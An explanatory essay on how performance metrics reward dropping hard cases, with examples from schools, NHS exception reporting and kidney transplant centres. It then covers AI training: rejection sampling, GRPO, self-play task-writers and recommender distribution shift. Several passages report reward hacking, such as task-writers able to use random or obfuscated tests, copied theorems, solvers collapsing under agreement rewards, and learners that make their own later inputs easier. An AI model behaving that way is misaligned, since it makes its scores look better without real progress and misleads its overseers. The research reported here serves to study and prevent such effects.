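According to Schools Week's *Just 1 in 6 pupils pass English and maths GCSE*, 17% of pupils who appeared to have left through a managed move reached at least grade 4 in both English and maths, compared with 64% nationally and 6% of permanently excluded pupils. Most of the gap between moved pupils and the national figure may have existed before they moved, because schools rarely arrange a move for a pupil who is doing well. To estimate the harm from moving, researchers would need to compare these pupils with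 similar pupils who stayed.

### Patients whom British doctors exempted

In 2004 Britain's National Health Service began paying family practices partly by results. According to *Doctor behaviour under a pay for performance contract* (Gravelle, Sutton and Ma, 2007), the scheme determined about a quarter of family doctors' income and used 65 clinical indicators, such as the share of patients with a given disease who received the right treatment. For each indicator, payment rose steadily between a lower and an upper threshold, then stopped rising.

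The practice supplied the denominator itself by reporting how many of its patients had the disease and subtracting those it considered unsuitable for the treatment. Doctors call this *exception reporting*.

Doran and colleagues examined the first year's records from English practices. Healthcare Economist's *Pay for Performance Programs in the United Kingdom* (2009) quotes their main results. The median practice exempted 6% of patients, and a small number of practices seem to have achieved high scores by exempting very many. The exception rate was also the best predictor of a practice's score, with a 1% higher rate associated with 0.31% higher reported achievement.

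That relationship can't show whether the exemptions were improper, because exempting a patient who really can't take a drug also raises the score, as intended. The size of the effect is still informative if the percentages are percentage points and the relationship is causal. If practices exempted only patients who would have missed the target, a score of 80% would rise by about 0.8 points for each 1% of patients exempted. A rise of 0.31 points would mean that about half of the exempted patients would have met the target anyway, which does not look like a systematic attempt to remove failures. But a few practices could easily have removed failures without it showing in the average.

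According to Contemporary Pediatrics' *Exception Reporting Improves Pay-for-Performance Benefits* (2008), Doran and colleagues concluded in a later *New England Journal of Medicine* study that doctors rarely exempted patients to hide missed targets and that pay-for-performance schemes benefit from allowing exemptions.

Gravelle, Sutton and Ma instead used the upper threshold to look for gaming. A practice below it earns more if it exempts another patient who has missed the target, while a practice above it earns nothing extra. There is no obvious medical reason why patients should become less suitable for treatment just when exempting them would earn the practice more. Practices also differ in their patients and record-keeping, so it helps to compare exemptions within the same practice, where much of that stays constant.

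The three economists also tested the reported number of people with each disease. In a 2008 working paper, Gravelle and colleagues explain that a practice below the upper threshold could gain by reporting fewer patients with a condition, and a practice above it could gain by reporting more. So a doctor could shrink the denominator without exempting anyone, by not recording a diagnosis.

*Doctor Behaviour under a Pay for Performance Contract* (2010) concluded that differences in reported disease between practices, and in exception rates between and within practices, "suggest gaming". This is compatible with Doran's finding that gaming was rare, since a statistical test can detect a small tendency across many practices even if most exemptions are proper.

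Doctors can also respond to money without exempting anyone improperly. A doctor who is about to miss a target has a reason to search her records for patients who qualify for exemption, while a doctor already above the threshold may not bother. Both would be following the rules, but their exception rates would differ in the way the economists' test predicts for gaming. Only a review of the individual patients could distinguish proper exemptions from improper ones.

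An exempted patient stays registered with the practice, and her doctor may treat her just as before. But the doctor might stop trying, because the payment no longer depends on her. In a small London study, Dalton and colleagues found that exception rates for diabetes were substantially higher among ethnic minorities and people in deprived areas, so any such neglect would affect them more. Doctors, however, regard exemptions as an important protection against inappropriate treatment. One writer has argued that practices that properly involve patients in decisions should have higher exception rates, because some of those patients will decline treatment.

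### Candidates taken off transplant lists

American kidney transplant centres receive ratings based on how many recipients and transplanted kidneys survive the first year, adjusted for risk. The ratings exclude patients who leave the waiting list before a transplant. In 2007 the agency that runs Medicare linked the ratings to centres' funding, as Cleveland Clinic's *Regulation and Accountable Care in Kidney Transplantation* describes. Between 2013 and mid-2015, 60 of 188 adult kidney programmes received at least one low rating.

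The number of kidney transplants rose every year from 1989 to 2006, when it reached 17,095, and then stopped growing. The timing fits with the rule making centres more cautious, but the national total isn't enough to establish the cause, because the rule applied to the whole country at once and the number of transplants also depends on the supply of donated kidneys.

*Association of Candidate Removals From the Kidney Transplant Waiting List* (Schold, Buccini and colleagues, 2016) compared centres that had received low ratings with those that hadn't. It used national records of 315,796 candidates from 2007 to 2014, a period in which 29% of centres received at least one low rating. The low-rated centres removed significantly more candidates as "too sick" or for "other" reasons.

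A centre worried about its rating could more readily judge a candidate "too sick", but this difference alone doesn't show that low ratings caused the removals. A centre whose patients are sicker than their records suggest would probably have worse survival after transplants and more candidates who become too ill for one. A poor rating might also lead a centre to review its list and remove people for whom an operation really had become too dangerous.

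Data on individual kidney offers show in more detail how centres responded to the rating. Regulators treated a centre as failing if its bad outcomes exceeded 1.5 times the expected number. At that threshold, centres were 22% less likely to accept a kidney for a particular patient. They refused more of the medium- and high-risk kidney-patient pairings than the low-risk ones, which suggests that they did not trust the risk adjustment to protect them. Centres also turned down offers while still below the threshold, as would be expected if they were trying to avoid reaching it.

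A candidate who loses her place stays on dialysis unless another centre accepts her. Removal and refusal rates alone can't show whether she was better off without surgery. Because there are too few kidneys for everyone waiting, another patient may get the one she would have received, but a kidney that centres refuse until it is no longer usable helps no one.

Including the waiting list in the score would give centres less reason to remove patients from it, but could lead them to list fewer patients. In 2021 transplant officials consulted on a system that would judge several stages of care. One anonymous respondent, whose comments appear in HRSA's *Enhance Transplant Program Performance Monitoring System* (2021), raised this objection to counting deaths before transplant. The respondent noted that the lung programmes with the lowest death rates on this measure had few people on their lists,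 and feared that others would change whom they listed to match them.

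## How training on successes tilts a model towards easy problems

While a transplant centre decides to take a candidate off its waiting list, hard cases can drop out of an AI model's training data without anyone deciding to remove them. The model usually can't decline a training problem or influence who sends it one, and it attempts everything it receives. But when developers filter out its wrong answers, they keep more material from easy problems than from hard ones, because the model gets hard problems wrong more often.

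### How rejection sampling thins out hard problems

Rejection sampling needs problems with known answers, such as competition mathematics problems. A language model, the generator, writes several worked solutions to each problem. A program compares the final answer in each solution with the known answer and deletes the solutions that don't match. The developers then fine-tune the generator or a different model on the remaining solutions, adjusting its parameters so that it becomes more likely to write solutions like these.

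If the generator's pass rate on a problem is p, eight attempts yield 8p training examples on average. The chance of getting at least one is 1 − (1 − p)⁸.

| Pass rate | Average number of training examples | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 7.2 | almost 100% |
| 50% | 4 | 99.6% |
| 5% | 0.4 | 34% |
| 1% | 0.08 | 8% |

Suppose half the problems in a pool have a pass rate of 90% and the other half 5% (invented figures). If a model attempts each problem equally often and trains on its successes, the hard half supplies about 5% of the examples. More attempts don't change this share. With 100 attempts at each problem, nearly every hard problem appears in the training data at least once, but each hard problem supplies about 5 examples on average and each easy one about 90.

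As with the surgeon's 85 files, someone who checks the finished dataset one example at a time will find nothing wrong. They can see the tilt only by comparing the whole dataset with the original pool.

In *DART-Math*, Tong, Zhang and colleagues (2024) made that comparison for MetaMathQA, then one of the most effective training sets for mathematics. They looked at the part built by rejection sampling from MATH, a collection of competition problems that people have sorted into five levels of difficulty. Level 5, the hardest, is the largest group in MATH, but this part of MetaMathQA had no generated solution for 51.1% of the level-5 problems, and only 10.5% of its solutions were to level-5 problems. The tilt was milder for GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems, because the generator could solve most of them.

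One remedy is to fix the number of correct solutions instead of the number of attempts. In one version, the generator keeps trying each problem until it has 40 correct solutions, which takes about 44 attempts at a pass rate of 90% and 800 at a pass rate of 5%. In the other version, the quota rises in proportion to the failure rate, up to 192 solutions for the hardest problems, so the dataset leans towards hard problems. Both versions cap the number of attempts, so some very hard problems still fall short of their quota.

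The remedy works only if the generator can sometimes solve hard problems. Tong and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter generator solved 90% of a sample of MATH problems at least once when they gave it more than 100 attempts at each.

After training on this data, the language model Llama 3 8B scored 46.6% on MATH, up from 21.2%. Most of that gain could have come from training on any correct solutions, so a fairer comparison is with a dataset of the same size, about 590,000 examples, built by ordinary rejection sampling. Tong and colleagues report that their datasets did significantly better than this baseline across six mathematics benchmarks.

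Extra attempts at hard problems also produce more solutions that reach the right answer through faulty reasoning. The program checks only the final answer, and Tong and colleagues acknowledge that a correct answer doesn't guarantee correct reasoning. Suppose faulty reasoning reaches the right answer in 1% of attempts at any problem. One in 90 of the retained solutions is then faulty on an easy problem where sound reasoning succeeds in 89% of attempts, but half are faulty on a hard problem where it succeeds in only 1%.

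### Later versions of the remedy

Liu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Phase LLM Reasoning*, spend the extra attempts only on problems that are still unsolved. Each problem gets two attempts, any that remain unsolved get ten more, and those that survive this round get 100 more. A problem with a 5% pass rate then has a 99.7% chance of at least one correct solution. It yields 3.3 correct solutions on average, compared with 1.9 for a problem with a 90% pass rate, so the usual tilt is reversed. At a pass rate of 0.1%, however, the problem still has only about an 11% chance of entering the training data. (Liu and colleagues also report a rise from 6.7% to 16.7% on a 2024 mathematics competition, but it came from an earlier stage of training that taught the model to check and revise its answers.)

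Deng, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Rejection Sampling*, also use the failures. They build one training text per problem, which starts with some wrong attempts, each followed by a prompt to reconsider, and ends with a correct solution. Problems on which the generator fails often and in different ways get more wrong attempts. Llama 3 8B scored 51.4% on MATH when trained this way and 48.5% when trained on the same problems and correct solutions alone.

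This gives hard problems more space in the training data but still leaves out the hardest ones. Deng and colleagues exclude any problem that the generator failed in all 16 attempts, because they have no correct solution to end the text with. A problem with a 5% pass rate would be left out 44% of the time.

Their results also suggest that the tilt is only one influence on what a model learns. Another model, DeepSeekMath-7B, averaged 50.2% on six benchmarks after training on Deng and colleagues' 100,000 examples from ordinary rejection sampling, slightly above the 49.4% for Tong and colleagues' 590,000 examples. Deng and colleagues had a newer generator and a different set of problems, so the comparison suggests that a better generator and better problems can make up for leaving the tilt uncorrected, though it doesn't show that correcting the tilt is useless.

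### Why the gradient favours problems of middling difficulty

Reinforcement learning on checked answers uses wrong answers as well as right ones. The model attempts a problem, a program gives a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and training makes correct answers more likely and wrong ones less likely.

Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, set out the standard version, in which the aim is to raise the average pass rate over all problems. Let π(y) be the probability that the model gives answer y to a problem, and r its reward. The gradient, written ∇, is the direction in which to change the model's parameters, and its length shows how strongly the problem pulls on them. For a single problem with pass rate p,

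∇p = E[(r − p)∇log π(y)]

where E is the average over the model's answers. The quantity r − p, called the *advantage*, compares an answer's reward with the model's usual reward on that problem. A fraction p of the answers are right and have an advantage of 1 − p. The rest have an advantage of −p. Separating the two groups gives

∇p = p(1 − p)(u − v)

Here u is the average of ∇log π(y) over right answers and v is the average over wrong ones. The factor p(1 − p) peaks at 0.25, when the model solves the problem half the time. At a pass rate of 2% it is 0.0196, about 13 times smaller.

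The formula gives the same value, 0.0196, at pass rates of 2% and 98%. The consequences differ because the hard problem has 98 percentage points left to gain and the easy one has only 2. A small step along a problem's own gradient raises its pass rate in proportion to the square of the gradient's length. So if u − v has the same length for both problems, training on a problem with a 50% pass rate improves it about 160 times as fast as training on a problem with a 2% pass rate improves that problem.

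The pass mark had a similar effect on the teacher, because an extra hour of teaching achieved most with pupils near the mark. But a model uses the same parameters for every problem, so what it learns from problems of middling difficulty may help it with hard ones. If it does, the pass rates on the hard problems move into the range where those problems contribute more to training. The length of u − v also varies between problems, so p(1 − p) doesn't fully determine how much each one contributes.

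In rejection sampling, the number of training examples can exaggerate the tilt towards easy problems. If a model trains on its own correct answers, a problem contributes pu to the first step on average. The average of ∇log π(y) over all the model's answers, right and wrong, is zero, so pu + (1 − p)v = 0. Therefore pu = p(1 − p)(u − v), the same gradient as before. The 7.2 examples from an easy problem change the model little because it already writes such solutions nearly every time. This equality fails if another model generated the solutions, as in Tong and colleagues' work, or once training has repeated the same examples many times.

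### Groups in which every attempt has the same result

In practice, nobody knows the exact pass rate. A popular method called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) estimates it from a group of attempts at the same problem. As Bu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Biases in Post-Training*, describe it, the advantage of attempt i is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − μ)/σ

where μ is the average reward in the group and σ the standard deviation. If every attempt fails, every reward equals the average, so all the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from the rewards. The same happens if every attempt succeeds. With G attempts, the chance of such a group is

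pᴳ + (1 − p)ᴳ

If a model makes eight attempts at a problem with a 2% pass rate, there is an 85% chance that the group is uninformative because all the attempts fail or all pass. The chance is also 85% at a pass rate of 98%, but less than 1% at 50%. With 64 attempts, the chance at a 2% pass rate falls to 27%, but each problem takes eight times as much computation.

Models solve many problems either almost every time or almost never. Deng and colleagues tested a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model on the DeepMath collection. It almost always solved about 40% of the problems and almost never solved about 18%. As training succeeds, more problems join the first group, and the model stops learning from them.

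Dividing by σ gives more weight to problems with pass rates near 0% or 100%. Suppose one attempt in a group of eight succeeds. Its advantage is 0.875 without the division and 2.65 with it. In an evenly split group, the division raises the advantage of a success only from 0.5 to 1. In very large groups, the division changes the factor p(1 − p) to √(p(1 − p)), so a problem with a 50% pass rate has 3.6 times the weight of one with a 2% pass rate, instead of 13 times. Training then in effect maximises the average of 2 arcsin √p, which rises faster than the pass rate near 0% and 100%.

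The correction is much weaker in small groups, because dividing by σ does nothing for a group whose rewards are all the same. With eight attempts per group, averaging over all possible results gives a ratio of about 9.

Bu and colleagues argue that training can also make the model worse at hard problems. Their mathematical model treats reasoning as a path through a tree, where common steps have a high probability and unusual steps a very low one. For example, one can tell that 3.9 is greater than 3.11 by comparing the digits from left to right or by subtracting, but finding out whether 0.8 + 3.1 exceeds 2.11 + 1.0 requires calculation. Training rewards the more common route, comparing digits, more often, so the model becomes less likely to do the calculation that the harder question needs.

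Bu and colleagues prove that, without any safeguard, rejection-sampling fine-tuning, GRPO and two other reinforcement-learning methods eventually reduce the probability of the rare route to almost zero. Leaving out easy problems helps to preserve that route, and so does penalising the model for moving too far from its original behaviour. The proof assumes a far simpler system than a real language model, and Bu and colleagues don't claim that it applies directly to large ones. It shows how forgetting could occur, but doesn't measure how much occurs in practice.

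### Training on only hard or only easy problems

If a model learns so little from very easy problems, a developer with a limited budget should get more from training on hard ones. Pikus, Tiwari and Ye (2025) tested this with GRPO in *Hard Examples Are All You Need*. They estimated each problem's difficulty from five or ten attempts by the untrained model, then trained a separate copy of the model on each of four subsets: the hardest tenth of the problems, the easiest tenth, the tenth nearest the median and a random tenth. Every copy had the same number of problems, attempts and training steps. The table shows how many percentage points each copy gained on GSM8K test problems.

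| Model | Easiest tenth | Middle tenth | Hardest tenth | Random tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 3.5 | 26.7 | 34.2 | 29.5 |
| Qwen3-14B | 8.3 | 24.3 | 39.4 | 34.9 |
| Phi-4 | 14.9 | 28.5 | 37.3 | 36.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 36.5 | 39.4 | 40.3 | 39.4 |

Training on the hardest problems worked best for every model, though for the last two it was only about one point better than training on a random selection. Training on easy problems worked much worse for the first three models but nearly as well for Llama, which was much weaker at GSM8K before training. Pikus and colleagues found that, with easy problems, a group of attempts had mixed results in 4% of training steps for Qwen3-4B and 21% for Llama. How easy a problem is depends on the model, and Llama still failed its easiest problems often enough to learn from them.

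A second task was to track objects as people swap them. Training on the hardest tenth of the problems raised Phi-4's score by 32.8 points, and training on the easiest tenth raised it by 29.6, a difference of four questions on a test of about 125. For Qwen3-4B, only the hardest problems produced a substantial gain, 13.6 points. These results are less certain than those from GSM8K because a tenth of the training problems was only about a dozen.

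Pikus and colleagues also claim that training on hard problems carries over better to much harder ones. They gave Qwen3-4B eight attempts at each of 15 questions from a 2025 mathematics competition. The copy trained on hard problems solved six questions (40%) at least once, compared with five (33.3%) before training. A difference of one question is too small to support the claim.

The paper's title also claims more than the theory supports. These models can sometimes solve the hardest tenth of a grade-school collection, and for Qwen3-4B those problems produced mixed results in 34% of training steps. If a model never solves the hardest tenth, every group of attempts fails and training on those problems teaches it nothing. An easier set would then be better, even if the aim is to solve hard problems eventually.

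In *Efficient Reinforcement Finetuning via Adaptive Curriculum Learning*, Shi, Wu and colleagues (2025) therefore adjust the difficulty of the training problems as the model improves. At each step, the model trains on the problems closest to a target difficulty. The target then rises if the model solved more than half of them and falls if it solved fewer, so a weak model gets easy problems first. They report that the method cut training time by up to half, and that a target success rate of 50% gave the best results of those they tried.

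Shi and colleagues' theoretical argument for a 50% success rate concerns how far the model should move from its starting point to do as well as possible on a problem, given a penalty for moving. That distance is at least p(1 − p)/2τ², where p is the model's success rate on the problem and τ sets the size of the penalty. This lower bound is highest at p = 0.5, but it doesn't determine the actual distance, so Shi and colleagues note that the argument doesn't prove that learning is fastest at 50%. The saving in time also assumes that someone has already rated the difficulty of the problems. For their experiments, they did this by having a model attempt each one 128 times.

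Leaving out easy problems altogether can harm a model's performance. Tong and colleagues gave hard problems larger quotas of generated solutions but still guaranteed every easy problem at least one, because they found that the model needed such examples to learn to solve easy problems. The human-written solutions in the original collection were not enough, partly because they were less detailed.

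### When the model writes its own problems

Some developers train a model on tasks that a model wrote. One model, the task-writer, invents a problem, and another, the solver, attempts it several times. A program checks the answers, and reinforcement learning updates both. Often a single model plays both roles under different instructions. This arrangement, called self-play, removes the need for a fixed pool of problems, but the task-writer's reward now influences how hard the problems are.

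If the task-writer's reward is s, the share of the solver's attempts that succeed, then trivial tasks are optimal, because a sum such as 1 + 1 gets the maximum reward every time. If the reward is 1 − s, impossible tasks are optimal. A common compromise is to give a reward of 1 − s when the attempts include both successes and failures, and zero otherwise.

Under this compromise, the best pass rate depends on the number of attempts. Suppose the solver makes eight, each with probability p of success. Averaged over all results, 1 − s would be 1 − p. But when all eight attempts fail, which happens with probability (1 − p)⁸, the task-writer gets 0 instead of 1. (When all eight succeed, 1 − s is already zero.) Its expected reward is therefore

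R(p) = (1 − p) − (1 − p)⁸

Setting the derivative to zero gives

8(1 − p)⁷ = 1, so p = 1 − 8^(−1/7) ≈ 0.257

With eight attempts per task, the task-writer's expected reward is highest, at 0.65, when the solver succeeds about 26% of the time. The best pass rate falls to 17% with 16 attempts and 6% with 64, because a larger group is more likely to include at least one success on a very hard task. At a 26% pass rate, the factor p(1 − p) in the solver's gradient is 0.19, about three quarters of its maximum, so with eight attempts the reward favors tasks the solver can learn from.

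*Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (Wei, Sun and colleagues, 2026) applies a version of this reward to programming. The model puts a bug into a working program and removes the tests that would reveal it. Then, in its other role, it tries to repair the program. The task-writer receives −1 if the bug fails certain checks, such as whether it makes tests fail. For a valid bug, it receives −0.8 if s is 0 or 1, and 1 − 1.8s otherwise. That is the compromise reward multiplied by 1.8, minus 0.8, so the best pass rate is again 25.7%, though Wei and colleagues put it at around 20%.

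The method raised the model's score by 10.4 percentage points on one benchmark of real software problems and 7.8 on another. It did better than reinforcement learning that trained on problems and tests people had written or selected. Wei and colleagues also turn some unsuccessful repairs, which rejection sampling would have thrown away, into new tasks for the solver.

The reward for difficulty seems to have contributed little to that success. When Wei and colleagues replaced it with a reward that depended only on whether the bug was valid, the results were almost as good. They suggest that the task-writer can't learn enough about what makes a bug hard from a single noisy number based on eight attempts. The instructions mattered more. When they just asked for a bug, the model tended to change one line, for example by replacing a 0 with a 1, which taught the solver little. Asking it to remove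 large pieces of code produced better tasks.

*CompassPlay* (2026) gives similar evidence from another programming experiment. It compares the compromise reward, which it credits to a system called Absolute Zero, with training in which only the solver earns a reward. The compromise reward led to an average score of 56.9% on programming benchmarks, compared with 55.0% for solver-only training. On mathematics, which was not part of the training tasks, the compromise reward averaged 47.7% and solver-only training 48.0%. The experimenters trained the solver-only version once, so small differences could be due to chance.

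### Tasks at the right difficulty that teach nothing

A task-writer can reach the ideal pass rate without helping the solver improve. Wei and colleagues point out that the task-writer could write a test that passes at random 26% of the time, whatever the solver does. If the rules forbid random tests, it could put the randomness into the program and scramble the code so that the solver can't find it. Wei and colleagues present these strategies only as theoretical possibilities.

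A less contrived possibility is that the task-writer varies only one feature of its tasks. If the solver often fails at long multiplication, the task-writer can keep adding digits until the pass rate is right, and add more whenever the solver improves. The solver then gets better only at multiplication. Wei and colleagues recommend basing the tasks on large and varied collections of real code and stopping self-play before the task-writer falls into this pattern.

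Wolf, Watts and colleagues (2026) observed a similar narrowing in *Breaking the Solver Bottleneck*. They wanted tasks that the solver would get right one, two or three times in eight. Without special training, the task-writer rarely produced them. For programming puzzles, it succeeded 10.1% of the time with one solver and 5.3% with a stronger one. The training raised these figures to 20.0% and 12.6%, but the tasks then tended towards a single topic.

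To save computation during this training, Wolf and colleagues used a small predictor instead of running the solver on every new task. The predictor estimated from a language model's internal activity whether a task would be in the right range. The task-writer could therefore earn a high reward by repeating any topic the predictor rated highly. When they used several predictors and counted only the lowest estimate, the range of topics narrowed less, and the share of suitable tasks was still 86% higher than before training.

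*CompassPlay* tries to reward the task-writer directly for useful tasks. Two tasks with the same pass rate may exercise different skills, so it compares the change each task would make to the solver's parameters with the change a set of reference problems would make. The reward is higher when the two changes point in more similar directions. In the programming experiment, with 32 mathematics problems as the reference, this raised the averages to 58.4% on programming and 50.4% on mathematics.

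The same idea went wrong in an experiment on proving theorems. The reference for each new theorem was the proof of an existing theorem, which the task-writer could see. The surest way to match that proof's effect on the solver was to write the same theorem again, perhaps with different names. After 75 rounds, 96% of the theorems eligible for the reward were near copies. Under the ordinary reward for difficulty, copying fell below 1%. Scaling the new reward by how much the wording differed from the original suppressed the copying. In the programming experiment, the task-writer never saw the reference problems, so it couldn't copy them.

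### Filtering tasks before the solver sees them

Changing the reward may not be enough. In *Survive or Collapse*, Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026) trained a model to write short programs and predict what they would print. The task-writer's reward was 1 minus the solver's success rate, even for tasks the solver never got right, so impossible tasks earned the highest reward. But a filter admitted a program to the training data only if it ran successfully and printed the same thing on two runs.

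With the filter, accuracy rose from about 14% to between 67% and 71%. Without it, accuracy fell below 1% in all four versions of the reward tested. Even the two versions in which a program checked the solver's answers against the true output failed, because the training data filled up with programs whose output the solver couldn't learn to predict. Their output varied from run to run or depended on details such as how the computer displays decimals.

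In the other two versions, the solver earned its reward by giving the same answer as in its other attempts, even if that answer was wrong. This can make any problem look easy. Shafayat and colleagues trained a model on mathematics problems by rewarding it for agreeing with its own majority answer. At first it improved about as fast as a model trained on the correct answers. With longer training on some sets of problems, its reward rose sharply while its accuracy collapsed, and it ended up giving nearly the same final answer to every problem.

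Pu and colleagues repeated the experiment in a simple artificial language in which every program has exactly one output. Without the filter, the solvers rewarded for agreement still collapsed, while those rewarded for correct answers stayed close to their starting accuracy. Ambiguous tasks therefore explain why the solvers rewarded for correct answers failed in the first experiment, and rewarding agreement explains why the others collapsed. With the filter, even the solvers rewarded for agreement improved in both languages.

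When a filter is only partly effective, the problem can go unnoticed for a while. In a version of their experiment that rewarded agreement, Pu and colleagues let through a random share of the programs that should have failed the check. When they admitted 5% of these programs, the gap between the solver's reward and its true accuracy during training rose from 0.16 to 0.44. Accuracy on separate test problems of the same kind did not collapse until they admitted 40%, and a broader average over several kinds of problem held up even longer.

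## Learning systems that change who uses them

Unlike a model that trains on a fixed set of problems, a news site's recommender can drive its hard cases away, because readers who dislike its suggestions stop visiting. In an invented example, a site has 1,000 readers a day, and its owners judge the recommender by how often it correctly predicts which article a reader will click. It is right for 80% of the 600 readers with steady habits and 40% of the 400 with varied tastes, or 64% overall. If 300 of the readers with varied tastes leave, accuracy rises to 74%, even though the recommender predicts nobody's clicks any better and makes only 520 correct predictions a day instead of 640.

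*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) named this effect. Auto-induced distributional shift is a change in a learning system's inputs caused by the system's own outputs. A recommender can change who uses the site and what a given person likes to read. Such shifts are sometimes intended. If a collision alarm works, drivers brake and the crashes it predicted don't happen. The news site's owners, however, wanted better predictions for their existing readers.

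### Present, revealed and pursued incentives

Under the acceptance rule, the news site's score improves whenever a reader who is less predictable than average leaves. Whether a learning system will act on this incentive depends on how it learns, so Krueger and colleagues distinguish three conditions. An incentive for a behaviour is *present* to the extent that the behaviour would improve performance. It is *revealed* to a learner if the learner, given enough capacity and training, would come to behave that way more often than chance, and *hidden* otherwise. A learner *pursues* the incentive if it does behave that way.

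The incentive to lose varied readers exists on the news site, but it stays hidden from a program that adjusts itself after each click to predict that click better, because the adjustment doesn't depend on who comes back tomorrow. If the owners run twenty versions for a month and keep the most accurate, they reveal the incentive, because their comparison rewards any version that has lost its varied readers. The surviving version may still not act on the incentive, perhaps because it is too difficult to work out which articles put those readers off.

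### A test with two targets

Krueger and colleagues built a task to find out which training methods reveal such an incentive, and made it so simple that a learner should pursue any incentive revealed to it. At each step, the learner predicts two random numbers, y₁ and y₂, with no information to go on. Both have a mean of zero, and the variance of y₂ is always 1. The variance of y₁ is zero if the learner's previous prediction for y₂ was above 0.5, and σ² otherwise.

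The penalty is the squared error, so the best prediction for the current step is zero for both numbers. If the learner predicts ŷ₂ for the second number, its expected squared error on that number is

E[(y₂ − ŷ₂)²] = 1 + ŷ₂²

A prediction just above 0.5 therefore adds about 0.25 to the expected error now. It also ensures that y₁ is zero at the next step, which reduces the expected error there by σ². A learner that always predicts just above 0.5 has an expected error of about 1.25 per step after the first, compared with 1 + σ² for one that always predicts zero. Its error is lower if σ² is greater than 0.25, but only because it has made the task easier.

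Ordinary training almost never found this gain because it moves each prediction in the direction that reduces the current error. It does not account for the reduction in error at the next step, so ŷ₂ keeps returning towards zero.

Krueger and colleagues then added *population-based training*, which runs many learners side by side. After a set number of steps, it replaces the worst-scoring fifth with copies of learners from the best-scoring fifth. It also randomly changes settings such as the learning rate, which controls how far a prediction moves at each step. Because the targets are random, some learners will have a ŷ₂ above 0.5 by luck. They then face an easier y₁, so they tend to score well and get copied, along with their current predictions. With large populations, this often produced learners that predicted y₂ less accurately but faced an easier y₁. Larger populations and more frequent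 copying made this outcome more common, as the researchers had expected.

The copying step was enough to favour learners that had made their own later cases easier, even though the error measure had not changed and no individual learner had a rule that looked ahead. The same thing happened to the hospital board that renewed the contracts of the surgeons with the lowest mortality rates and ended up with surgeons from healthy districts.

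A second test showed that copying isn't always necessary. In a version of the prisoner's dilemma, an agent plays against its own previous move. Defecting raises its current reward by half a point but lowers its next reward by a full point. The researchers set the agent to value only the current reward, so it should always defect. But in 10 of 30 runs, an agent using a standard method called Q-learning cooperated most of the time. Q-learning estimates each action's value from the rewards received when taking it. An agent that tends to repeat its moves mostly cooperates after cooperating, when rewards are higher, so it can wrongly estimate that cooperating is the better action. These runs used a specially chosen starting point. Without it, the agent always learned to defect.

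### Moving the learners around

Krueger and colleagues tried to hide the incentive again by *context swapping*. They made one copy of the environment for each learner and moved every learner to a different copy at each step. A learner that predicts 0.51 still incurs the extra 0.25, but the next learner to arrive gets the easier y₁. This lowers the first learner's score relative to the others, so the copying step no longer favours it. The method works if there are more learners than steps between rounds of copying, because no learner then returns to a copy of the environment before the next round.

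In both tests, context swapping reduced the unwanted behaviour to nearly the level seen with ordinary training. It was less reliable in small populations with very frequent copying. With ten learners and copying at every step, agents in the prisoner's dilemma still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

The researchers also simulated a news service with ten types of user and ten types of article. At each step one user arrives, the recommender puts an article at the top of the page, and the user clicks on something. Users of that type then become more or less likely to visit, depending on how much the top article interested them, and they always become more interested in the top article's type. The researchers built this shift into the simulation, so the results aren't evidence that real services lose readers this way. They were testing whether population-based training makes the shift faster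 or larger.

The simulation was run in 20 trials with 20 learners each, with and without copying. The audience usually collapsed to a single type of user within a few hundred steps. In this simulation, a type that visits often and likes what it sees will visit even more, so the collapse alone doesn't mean that a recommender was pursuing anything. Copying made accuracy rise faster and made the audience and users' interests change faster. Among learners with the same accuracy, those trained with copying had caused more shift than those trained without it when accuracy was above 60%, and less when it was below.

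Krueger and colleagues suggest that only fairly strong learners can exploit the incentive. The 60% figure does not establish a general threshold. A uniform audience is easier to predict, so accuracy in this simulation is partly a result of the shift. The findings also depended on a fairly even mix of users at the start and on the audience changing faster than users' interests.

Context swapping failed here. With copying, it did not notably change the speed or size of the shift, and without copying it slowed learning. The researchers attribute this to the environments drifting apart, so that the best recommendations in one may be wrong in another. If one environment has filled up with sports fans and another with readers of political news, a learner that moves between them faces a different task each time.

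Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, propose estimating how a new recommender would change people's preferences before releasing it. They make this estimate with a model of users trained on past behaviour, and penalise changes outside a range they treat as safe. That range could be based on how preferences would have changed without the recommender. The method's reliability depends on how accurately the model predicts people's responses to a system they haven't yet used.

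### When badly served users leave

A service can also lose the users it serves worst if its training never rewards their departure. Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, modelled a service that retrains on data from its current users. In the simplest version, each user leaves with a probability equal to the error rate r for her group, and b newcomers join the group in every round. A group of n users then becomes

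n′ = n(1 − r) + b

If a group gains b newcomers a month and the share of its users who leave each month equals a constant error rate r, its size settles at b/r. Suppose two groups each gain 100 newcomers a month, and a speech recogniser makes errors on 10% of one group's requests and 40% of the other's. The groups settle at 1,000 and 250 users. The average error rate is then 16% among current users but 25% among newcomers, half of whom belong to each group. A published error rate based on current users is therefore lower than the average for newcomers, even though no one was refused service.

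Retraining can make this worse, because four fifths of the data now comes from the group that the recogniser already serves well. Hashimoto and colleagues show that starting with equal groups may not prevent it. In one of their examples, the service must give everyone the same number. Half its users want 1 and half want −1, a user's loss is the squared distance from what she wants, and a fraction e^(−loss) of each group stays for the next round. Training sets the number to the average of what current users want, which is zero if the groups are equal. If one group has a small lead of d users, the number moves towards that group and more of its members stay. Working through their assumptions gives a lead in the next round of about

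d′ = (3/e)d ≈ 1.10d

Any gap that arises by chance therefore grows by about 10% each round. If users were less likely to leave after a poor result, the gap could shrink instead.

The overall score may not show that a system is losing the users it serves badly. *Causal Modeling for Fairness in Dynamical Systems* (2019) points out that overall accuracy in Hashimoto's model can even improve as the badly served group shrinks.

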